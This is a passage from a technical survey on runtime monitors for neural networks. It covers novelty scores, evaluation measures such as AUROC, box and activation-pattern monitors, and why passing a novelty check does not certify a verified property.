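where s(x) is the gradient of log p(x) and κ(x) measures how sharply log p curves downwards. For a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, s(x) = −x and κ(x) = n, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/n. This is close to 1 on the typical set and 0 at the origin. ReSCOPED records which ratios are common among in-distribution inputs and gives a high novelty score to any unusual ratio, whether large or small. It also works on features instead of pixels, which lets it use a much smaller diffusion model.

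### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold τ without any novel inputs. They compute the score on in-distribution inputs held out from training and choose τ so that 95% of them pass. Reusing the training inputs could make τ far too low. For example, under the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, every training input is at distance zero from itself, so τ would be zero.

If later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, about 95% of them will also pass. The standard error of this percentage is about 0.3 points with 5,000 held-out inputs and about 2.2 points with 100. The engineer can therefore choose the acceptance rate on ordinary inputs in advance. This is a major practical advantage over certified balls around training images, which contain hardly any new images. However, the choice does not determine how many novel inputs will pass.

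A threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs may still reject too many. A camera that takes 30 images per second would trigger 5,400 rejections an hour on ordinary scenes, probably in bursts because successive images look alike. Setting the threshold so that 99.9% of held-out inputs pass reduces this to about 108 an hour, but also lets more novel inputs through.

### What the evaluation measures count

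Researchers compare scores on a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

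AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of OOD images that a monitor accepts when its threshold lets 95% of in-distribution images pass. The public benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the name for the share of in-distribution images that a monitor rejects when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

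The two definitions can give very different false-positive rates. Suppose in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 91%, and the false-positive rate is 25% under the first definition and 61% under the second.

Neither measure reflects how rare novel inputs are in operation. If one input in 1,000 is novel, 100,000 inputs include 100 novel ones. With the first threshold in this example, the monitor rejects about 75 of them, but also 4,995 ordinary inputs, so only about 1.5% of the inputs it rejects are novel.

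These measures use labels that record which distribution an input came from, not whether the network's output violated the required property, so a false-positive rate of 25% does not mean that the check misses 25% of violations. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how well different scores separate OOD images from ImageNet photographs. The maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 90.7% against photographs that the network classified correctly, but only 67.7% against those it misclassified, since misclassified photographs often have low softmax values too. Rejecting a misclassified photograph counts as a mistake in a benchmark, although a safety engineer would want it rejected.

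GRAM, a score computed from statistics of neuron values in several layers, reached 89.7% in both cases, so by the benchmark's standard it handles misclassified photographs much better. Krumpl and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate correctly classified photographs from misclassified ones. GRAM's AUROC was 50.0%, no better than guessing, while the maximum softmax probability reached 84.8%.

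### Results on recent benchmarks

OpenOOD divides its test sets into near-OOD images, which are hard to distinguish from the in-distribution data, and far-OOD images, which are easier. The table gives AUROC values from Zhang and colleagues for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger one trained on ImageNet. ASH is a variant of the energy score that first removes some neuron values and rescales the others.

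| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis, with class means | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no score is best in every setting, and newer studies have found the same. Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the highest average AUROC, at 87.1%. SCALE, another method that rescales neuron values, was the strongest on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but fell to 67.0% on ViT-B/16, a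 transformer.

How a network was trained can change the ranking of scores, even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of score and training method explained another 21%, far more than the score or the training method alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but this was only 5.15 out of 21. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

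In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) attribute the instability of methods that modify neuron values to differences in how those values are distributed. Their alternative has no settings to tune. It sorts an input's neuron values by size and replaces them with a fixed profile taken from in-distribution data.

The kind of novelty can matter just as much. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) compared 19 scores on one digit classifier. GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient inside the network, had the highest AUROC (89%) on digits with added noise. Its AUROC on digits with inverted colours was 0%, so it rated every inverted digit as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

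Some of the other differences in that comparison may be errors. The energy is nearly the negative of the largest logit, so the two scores should rank inputs almost identically once their signs are matched. Yet in all five tests that Azeem and colleagues highlight, the two scores' AUROC values add up to 100%, as they would if one score had the wrong sign. A wrong sign cannot explain GradNorm's results of 89% and 0%, because correcting it would change them to 11% and 100%.

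Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from labelling errors in ImageNet. They collected 655 validation images that show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, the most accurate of their classifiers, with thresholds that let 95% of ImageNet images pass. The best score for each dataset accepted 1.2% of the images in a set of plant photographs, 16.9% in NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set, and 65.0% in the new set. Across 15 datasets, seven scores came first at least once. Reporting the best score for each dataset overstates the performance an engineer could expect, because nobody knows in advance which novel inputs will arrive.

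The researchers also tested networks that compare images with text labels. Adding about 25,000 labels for things outside the 1,000 classes reduced the best acceptance rate to 51.2%. When they supplied the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, the average over eight networks fell to 13.8%. These networks' features therefore contain enough information to recognise most of the images as novel, but the score cannot use it unless the alternatives are specified.

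### Scores on the activations of large models

Simple novelty scores have improved with large pretrained models. Barkley and colleagues took features from DINOv3, a family of vision models, without changing the models or using class labels, and fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to the in-distribution features. With 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and the smallest model, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 71.4% on SSB-hard and 70.0% on NINCO, OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets. With the largest model they tested, it reached 86.5% and 90.8%. ReSCOPED, a more elaborate method, performed about as well on that model, reaching 85.5% and 91.0%.

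Good features may matter more than a sophisticated formula. In the 2023 OpenOOD results, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on near-OOD ImageNet images, but in Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments, variants of it had the lowest false-positive rate on most of the classifiers.

For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the neuron values that the language model Qwen3 computes for the words of a request. On CLINC150, where the task is to recognise requests that a digital assistant does not support, the Mahalanobis distance reached 85.6% with the smallest Qwen3 model and 90.3% with the largest, which has four billion parameters. With the much older model BERT, it reached 79.1%. Greater scale did not help on a second test, separating film reviews from other texts, where BERT reached 96.5% and the largest Qwen3 model 95.1%.

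In these experiments, the engineer fits the novelty score on examples of the current task, not on the language model's original training data, so a request may count as novel even if that data contains thousands like it. This suits an assistant with a limited job, because the monitor can reject requests outside that job before the model starts to write an answer.

### Cost and graded answers

Most scores need little computation compared with running the network. ResNet-50 takes about four billion multiplications per image and has 2,048 features in its last layer before the logits. A Mahalanobis score with 1,000 class means adds about six million multiplications, or 0.15%. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds per request for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a consumer graphics card. Unlike complete verification, these scores also remain practical for very large networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues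 computed them on a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

Nearest-neighbour and likelihood scores can need much more computation and memory. Gursoy and Mansard note that the nearest-neighbour score searches the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. With 2,048 features each, this takes about 2.6 billion multiplications and ten gigabytes of memory. The diffusion model that confused house numbers with familiar photographs needed 1,000 network evaluations per image.

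Because the score is a number, the system can respond in stages. A car could slow down when the score is moderately high and ask the driver to take over only when it is very high. The engineer can also use a lower threshold where the fallback is good, and sort recorded inputs by score to decide which to label first. None of these uses requires the score to be a probability. To state how often the network fails at a given score, the engineer must measure its errors on labelled inputs from the same operating conditions.

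## Exact tests of regions drawn from training data

A monitor can also summarise the training data as an explicit set of neuron values, usually from a layer close to the output, and reject every input whose values fall outside the set. The membership test is exact, but the set is certified only if an engineer proves a property on it.

### Patterns of active neurons

The monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka present in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* records only which ReLU neurons of a layer are active. An engineer builds it after training:

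1. Run the network on the training images again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, write 1 for every active neuron in the chosen layer and 0 for every inactive one. A layer of 40 neurons gives a word of 40 bits.
3. Store the words separately for each class.
4. Optionally, add every word that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance.

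At runtime, the monitor looks up the new input's word in the store for the predicted class and rejects the input if the word is missing.

The store is a binary decision diagram, the structure that Boniol and colleagues used to compress the ACAS Xu tables. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many words the diagram holds. Similar words are also easy to add, because the diagram can skip a bit. Skipping each bit of 001 in turn gives –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value. These patterns cover 001 and its three neighbours, 101, 011 and 000. For a 40-bit word, allowing up to two bits to differ adds 820 words.

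Building the diagram is harder than using it, and the practical limit is around 200 bits. For larger layers, the researchers monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score. In the last hidden layer, these are the neurons with the largest weights (positive or negative) to that class's output.

The monitor was tested on an MNIST classifier, using all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer, and on a classifier of German traffic signs (GTSRB). For the traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer.

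| Data and tolerance | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 bits | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST, 2 bits | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign, 0 bits | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign, 1 bit | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign, 2 bits | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign, 3 bits | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With a higher tolerance, the monitor catches fewer errors, but a larger share of the images it rejects are misclassified. The MNIST percentages correspond to 10,000 images, 119 of them misclassified. With no tolerance, the monitor rejected 766 images and caught 82 of the errors, or 69%. With a tolerance of two bits, it rejected 60 images and caught 19 errors, or 16%. The stop-sign percentages fit a sample of 240 images. If that was the sample size, the 54.54% represents six errors among 11 rejections, which is too few for a reliable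 estimate.

### Boxes around neuron values

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the neurons' values instead. For each class, it collects the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images and stores each neuron's smallest and largest values. In a small example, one class has the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39), so its box runs from 0 to 0.04 in one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the other. The monitor accepts an input if its feature vector lies in a box for the predicted class.

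If the vectors of a class form two distant groups, a single box also contains the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the vectors into clusters first and draw one box around each. They use k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and increase k until another centre brings little improvement.

Smaller clusters also cause more false alarms. Suppose a new image comes from the same distribution as the m training images behind a box. The probability that it has the largest or smallest value in a particular neuron is at most 2/(m + 1), so the probability that it falls outside the box in any of d neurons is at most 2d/(m + 1). With 40 neurons, this limit is 1.3% for 6,000 images and roughly 13% for a cluster of 600.

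To test whether the monitor detects unfamiliar classes, the researchers trained networks on only some of the classes in a data set, such as the digits 0 to 4, and then ran them on test images of all classes. They repeated this with different numbers of known classes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The traffic sign data set, GTSRB, had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few for tight boxes, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%.

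The MNIST monitor watched four layers and accepted an input only if it passed the test at every layer. It took 2.1 seconds to check 10,000 images on a laptop, or about 0.2 milliseconds each. Clustering took 159 seconds but is done only once. The researchers' version of the activation-pattern monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer of 40 neurons, and construction ran out of memory at 84 neurons. They attribute the slower running time to the time needed to evaluate Boolean formulas. But a lookup in a finished decision diagram takes only one step per neuron, so much of the difference may come from the implementation.

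Other shapes did worse than boxes. Balls were too coarse because neurons have different ranges. Octagons, which are boxes with extra limits on each pair of neurons, took 121 seconds for one layer and performed worse than boxes in four layers.

### What a rejection proves

The store contains the pattern or feature vector of every training image used to build it, so a rejected input must differ from all of them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* calls this a "sure guarantee". If the pattern monitor rejects an input with predicted class c, no correctly classified training image of class c had a pattern within the chosen tolerance of the input's pattern. This holds for new inputs from any distribution, whereas an estimated error rate may become wrong when conditions change.

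The guarantee covers only the training data. The rejected pattern may have occurred in an image of another class or in one the network misclassified. The network may also be right about the rejected input. At a tolerance of two bits, 41 of the 60 rejected MNIST images were false alarms because the network had classified them correctly, even though their patterns were new.

Acceptance proves even less. Suppose two neurons had the values 5 and 1 for a training image of a stop sign. A new image with the values 0.2 and 0.1 has the same pattern, 11, although both neurons barely respond. If the network calls it a stop sign, the monitor accepts it, whatever the image shows. A box would probably exclude this vector, but boxes also contain combinations of values that never occurred in the training data. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box need not belong to the box's class.

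They also define a converged monitor, whose boxes would not grow with any further example of a known class. Such a monitor never rejects a correct prediction. To simulate convergence, the researchers added the test images of known classes to the data that define the boxes. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because the monitor was then tested on images used to define its boxes. The larger boxes often detected unknown classes almost as well as the original ones. In practice, nobody can confirm from a finite sample that a monitor has converged.

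### Refining the regions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, add "incorrect" boxes around the feature vectors of images that the network wrongly assigned to a class. The monitor accepts inputs that lie only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertain" for inputs that lie in both a "correct" and an "incorrect" box, and rejects all others.

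To measure how much empty space clustering removes, Wu and colleagues divided the single large box into a grid and counted the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. They then built 480 monitors for an MNIST classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and 12 clustering settings. Finer clusters usually eliminated the "uncertain" verdicts, but they warn that this can happen simply because boxes shrink around single examples. They also had little data on errors, because the network's training accuracy was 99.76%. It misclassified only about 144 of the 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class.

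*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training inputs that have the same activation pattern, merges groups whose patterns differ in only a few bits, and draws a box around each resulting cluster. The network is linear over the inputs that share a pattern, so a box that spans fewer patterns corresponds to fewer separate pieces of the input space.

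The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a monitor that gives each neuron a range around its mean and rejects an input only if more than a set number of neurons fall outside their ranges. Another monitor stores all the binary words in an array, and a graphics processor compares them with the new word in parallel, which avoids the decision diagram and its size limit. For 60,000 words of 40 bits, the array takes only 300 kilobytes. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) turns the box test into a score, the distance from a cluster's centre relative to the size of its box. Its method adjusts the threshold as a person labels rejected inputs.

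The set can also grow during operation. The algorithm in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) looks for earlier inputs within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the current one. A decision diagram quickly finds candidates, and an exact comparison removes those that are too far away.

### Proving a property from a feature layer onwards

None of these monitors comes with a proof about the network's outputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, show how to add one. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point and orientation for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network's output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

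Verifying this from the pixels is impractical because the network is too large and nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as inequalities on pixel values. The researchers therefore divide the network f into two parts:

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where h computes the feature vector and g represents the remaining layers. They also train a small classifier c that reads the feature vector and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right. Let U be the set of unsafe outputs, here those that steer far to the left.

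Suppose a set S contains h(x) for every possible image x. Their lemma says that if no vector v in S satisfies both

c(v) = 1 and g(v) ∈ U,

then f gives no unsafe output on any image with c(h(x)) = 1. The reason is that h(x) is itself a vector in S, and f(x) = g(h(x)). The verifier only has to examine g and c, which are much smaller than the whole network.

Finding a suitable S is difficult. An engineer can calculate limits on the neuron values from the range of possible pixel values, but the resulting set also allows for images of pure noise, on which the property may well fail. Cheng and colleagues instead used a polytope S̃ around the feature vectors of training images from a section of the German A9 motorway. S̃ may not contain the feature vector of every future image, so the proof covers an image only if h(x) lies in S̃, which the monitor checks at runtime. Engineers call this assume-guarantee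 verification, because the proof assumes a condition that another part of the system has to ensure.

If the proof succeeds, the inputs with h(x) in S̃ form a certified set for the property "if c(h(x)) = 1, the output is not in U". This set has no simple description in terms of pixels, but its membership test is exact and adds little computation because the network already computes h(x). Rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee only if they occur in the later layers, the classifier or the test itself, because the monitor tests the vector that the program actually passes to g, including any rounding errors from the early layers.

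### Why plain boxes were too loose

A loose region causes more trouble here than in novelty detection, because a single bad vector in it makes the proof fail. Suppose two neurons have the values (v₁, v₂) = (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.9) on three training images, the later layers compute v₁ − v₂, and any output above 0.5 is unsafe. The box around these values contains (1, 0.1), which gives an output of 0.9, so the verifier finds a counterexample. But the two neurons never differ by more than 0.1 on the training images. If the engineer adds this limit to the box, the output cannot exceed 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

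Cheng and colleagues did the same for the Audi network. When the bounds from the smallest and largest values were too loose, they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons in the layer. For d neurons, this adds d − 1 differences to check, while an octagon limits every pair.

With this region, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the classifier detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in that case, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. A proof may also fail only because S̃ contains a vector that no real image produces.

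### The classifier's error probability

The monitor checks whether h(x) lies in S̃, but not whether the classifier c is right about the road. The researchers first assume that c makes no mistakes on any image, then consider what happens if it does. If c detects a right-hand bend where there is none, the proof only covers an additional image, but if c overlooks a real bend, the proof leaves out an image it was meant to cover. The researchers call the probability of this second error γ and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's outputs are safe on all training images where c overlooks a bend.

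γ is a share of all images, not just those with a right-hand bend. Suppose the road bends right in 10% of images and the classifier misses the bend in a tenth of those. Then γ is only 1%, but the proof leaves out 10% of the images with a right-hand bend. The engineer has to estimate γ from labelled images, and the estimate may not hold on another road or in different weather.

Some properties, such as a limit on the steering angle, avoid this problem because they apply to every image. They need no classifier, so there is no γ for inputs in the certified set. For other properties, a usable classifier may not exist. When the researchers tried to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers, the classifier did hardly better than chance. They suggest that these layers discard information the network does not need for its output.

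### Making the monitor robust to small changes

Tiny changes in lighting can push neuron values just outside a region built from training data. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that this could cause too many false alarms in a laboratory test on a race track. Cheng therefore replaces each training image with the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most Δ in every coordinate. Verification methods such as interval bounds then give lower and upper limits for each monitored neuron's value over this set.

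For a box monitor, the engineer extends the box to include these limits. For a pattern monitor, each bit is 1 if the neuron is active throughout the range and 0 if it is inactive throughout. Otherwise the monitor accepts either value. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ before its ReLU and the training input is (0.50, 0.45). If each input can vary by up to Δ = 0.02, the result lies between 0.01 and 0.09, so the bit is 1. With Δ = 0.03, the result lies between −0.01 and 0.11, so the monitor accepts either value. A decision diagram can store patterns with such bits without listing every combination of values.

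Cheng proves that if the monitor rejects an input, no training input lies within Δ of it. The same result holds if the engineer measures Δ in an inner layer before the monitored one. Cheng also extends the construction to patterns that use several bits per neuron to record which interval the neuron's value falls in. Cheng and colleagues point out in their tutorial that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning.

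On the race track, the best ordinary monitor rejected 0.62% of images under normal conditions. The robust version rejected 0.125%, while detecting darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often. At 30 images per second, this would reduce false alarms from about 670 to 135 an hour. Some monitors raised no false alarms but missed most of the unusual scenes.

"Provably robust" means that the monitor is proven to accept similar inputs, but the proof does not establish that the network handles them correctly. An engineer who wants a certified set must therefore enlarge the region and then verify the later layers on the enlarged region.

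### Starting from a generative model

Researchers have also tried to describe realistic images by the variables of a generative model. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a variational autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, on images from a driving simulator. They divide the space of compressed images z = E(x) into polytopes, each associated with a control action such as turning left. They then combine the decoder with the controller F and use a verifier to check the resulting network F(D(z)) on each polytope. To cover changes in brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur, they also train the autoencoder on altered images.

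A monitor could compute E(x) for each camera image and test whether it lies in a verified polytope. The proof would not directly apply to the system's behavior, because it covers the reconstruction D(E(x)) and the controller receives x. The Audi proof avoids this problem because the network passes h(x) itself to its later layers. To make the proof apply to this controller, an engineer would have to feed it the reconstruction or prove that the difference between the two images cannot change the action unacceptably.

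*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise uses generative models to specify realistic changes to images and acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model. When verification fails, an engineer can inspect the counterexample to see whether the tested network or the generative model is at fault, but a successful verification produces no counterexample and so cannot reveal realistic images that the generative model is unable to generate.

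Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, verify systems that send features instead of complete images over a radio link. An attacker may add noise to the features, and the proof covers the encoder, the decoder and the network that uses the decoder's output. Their tool proved 44% of 600 robustness properties. The assumption about the noise would be difficult to test at runtime, because the receiver gets only the noisy features and cannot determine how much of the signal is noise.

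*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) checks the assumption statistically instead. The method represents uncertainty about a vision network's output with confidence intervals and computes a bound on the probability that the whole system is safe. For a new environment, it uses data to estimate whether the intervals are still valid and weakens the guarantee if they probably are not. This avoids having to describe a set of acceptable images, but the check applies to the environment as a whole and does not assess individual images.

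## Why a low novelty score does not imply the verified property

Let P(x) mean that the required property holds at input x. A monitor that tests membership in a certified set C guarantees P(x) for every input it accepts, because certification proves P(x) for every x in C.

1. P(x) holds for every x in C.
2. The monitor accepts x only if x is in C.

P(x) therefore holds for every accepted input, regardless of where the inputs come from or how often each kind occurs. The guarantee applies on a new road or in fog as well as under familiar conditions.

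With a novelty score, the monitor accepts only inputs in the set A = {x : S(x) ≤ τ}. To conclude that P holds for an accepted input, an engineer must also show that P holds on all of A, which would follow if A lies inside C. Fitting S to training data and choosing τ so that 95% of held-out inputs pass establishes neither claim.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the point (0.9, 0.7) belongs to A but not to C. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because even at τ = 0, where the monitor accepts only the two training points, one of them, (0.8, 0.8), is outside C.

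### Distances from certified centres

Suppose a verifier has proved P on a ball of radius r around each of several centres, and the novelty score is the distance from x to the nearest centre. If the acceptance threshold τ is at most r, every accepted input lies in a certified ball, so P holds for it. The guarantee holds because thresholding this distance is itself a membership test for a union of balls.

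Some variations are harmless. If the k-th nearest centre is within r of x, the nearest one is too, so a larger k makes the monitor stricter without letting it accept anything outside the balls. Other variations break the argument:

- The score may use the wrong norm. An image can be very close to a centre in the ℓ∞ norm and still lie outside the certified ℓ2 ball around it.
- The centres may lack proofs. A nearest-neighbour score normally uses every training input, including those around which verification failed or nobody attempted it.
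- The score may measure distance between features. The proof then has to start at the feature layer, like the one for Audi's network.

A Lipschitz constant can replace the separate proof for each ball. Let q(x) be a number computed from the network's output that is positive only if P holds, such as the required class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance and q(z) is positive at a training input z, then P holds at every x closer to z than q(z)/L. This again gives a set of certified balls, whose radii take little computation but are tiny for an ordinary network.

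L has to be a proven upper bound. Estimating it from the steepest change between pairs of training inputs gives only a lower bound. For example, if q equals 1 at the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 but falls to −1 at 0.5, this estimate is zero.

A property that compares the network's output with the true value needs a second bound, on how much the true value can change between nearby inputs. Suppose P requires a network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle to be within two metres of the actual distance. Even if the estimate changes little between nearby inputs, the actual distance may change more. Physics may limit that change when the input is a few sensor readings, but changing a handful of pixels in a photograph can be enough to add or remove a pedestrian on the road.

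### Average error rates

An engineer may instead assume that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as a set of labelled calibration inputs. After fixing the threshold on other data, she counts how often P fails on the calibration inputs that the monitor accepts. If P never fails on 3,000 independent accepted inputs, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.1% of accepted inputs.

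This is useful, but it describes an average. With a camera that takes 30 images per second, there could still be 108 violations an hour. The violations may also be concentrated in one situation. If 1% of the accepted images show night driving and all the violations occur there, P fails on one night image in ten.

The estimate also assumes that operating conditions have not changed, which is what a novelty monitor exists to check. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs would enforce this assumption only if the score responded to every change that affects the error rate, but a low score means only that an input resembles the training data in the respects the score measures. Images taken in light fog might pass the threshold and still cause many more errors than the calibration images that passed.

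Deliberately altered inputs are a further problem because an attacker does not choose them at random from the calibration distribution. They can receive low scores, and Ferreira and colleagues consider them likely to fool monitors not designed to resist attacks.

### Errors on familiar inputs

Even a score that separates familiar from novel inputs well may prevent few errors. Suppose that 99% of inputs are familiar and the network gets 1% of them wrong, while 1% are novel and it gets half of them wrong. The monitor accepts 95% of the familiar inputs and 10% of the novel ones. Within each group, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For a million inputs, this gives:

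| | Familiar | Novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors without a monitor | 9,900 | 5,000 | 14,900 |
| Accepted inputs | 940,500 | 1,000 | 941,500 |
| Errors among accepted inputs | 9,405 | 500 | 9,905 |

The monitor reduces the error rate only from 1.49% to about 1.05%, and about 95% of the remaining errors are on familiar inputs. Better novelty detection would hardly help, because even a detector that accepted every familiar input and rejected every novel one would leave an error rate of 1%. About 91% of the 58,500 inputs the monitor rejects are false alarms.

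The result depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. If they made up 10% of inputs, the same monitor would reduce the error rate from 5.9% to about 1.6%. A novelty score is therefore most useful where conditions change often and the network performs poorly after they change.

The error rate also depends on whether the score is higher for familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. If the monitor in the table rejected half of these errors while still accepting 95% of familiar inputs, the error rate would fall to about 0.6%. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM separated correctly classified photographs from misclassified ones no better than chance, but the maximum softmax probability did much better. The GRAM result fits the assumption behind the table.

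### Testing a perfect detector

Researchers can simulate the perfect detector on test data by looking up which data set each image came from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* for 27 OOD data sets and two network architectures. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN) as familiar data, and for each they prepared three sets of images from other classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of adversarial images.

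They measured the perfect detector's recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejects. For images from other classes, where the network is always wrong, the median recall was below 0.93. The detector therefore accepted more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images, in at least half of these 18 tests. Recall was even lower for the other two kinds of OOD data.

One of the networks classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 55.2% of the images brightened to the level used in the tests. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images, including the 55.2% classified correctly, and accept all the originals, including the 6.3% misclassified. With equal numbers of both, the detector would catch about 88% of the errors, and 55% of its rejections would be false alarms.

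These recall values depend on the mix of images in the test, and the detector looks better when many of them are novel. A perfect detector would catch 94% of this network's errors if half the images were from other classes, but only 14% if 1% were, because most of the errors would then be on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, versions of the last two that first clip large neuron values, and the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues. Their ranking depended on the goal. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but it did not stand out at detecting OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching the network's errors.

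A simple box monitor without clustering caught 75% of the errors on average, and 68% of the inputs it rejected were errors. The share of errors caught varied widely across the 54 combinations of data set and network, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. When the researchers built the boxes only from correctly classified training images, the average share rose to 77%. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a few outliers are enough to enlarge a box.

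### What the scores respond to

Real novelty scores are far from perfect detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that fine-tuning will not fix this. Feature-based scores measure whether the network represents an input unusually, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

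A network learns the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because training had never required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features, which no monitor could do in practice. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC stayed more than five points below 100% on a difficult set of OOD images. A nonlinear classifier or another layer might separate the images better, so this result does not support their claim that the shortfall is irreducible. Separately, they found that restricting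 the Mahalanobis distance to the directions most useful for a particular OOD set raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. Directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know what novel inputs will look like cannot choose the right ones.

Scores based on logits can also fail to separate familiar images from OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be uncertain which label applies. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs. With thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, the scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks.

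The same happened with text. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accepted more than 95% of the examples from another data set, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, so the model may well classify many of its examples correctly. Accepting them counts as a failure to detect a new distribution, but it need not violate any property an engineer cares about.

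Li and colleagues examined several popular remedies:

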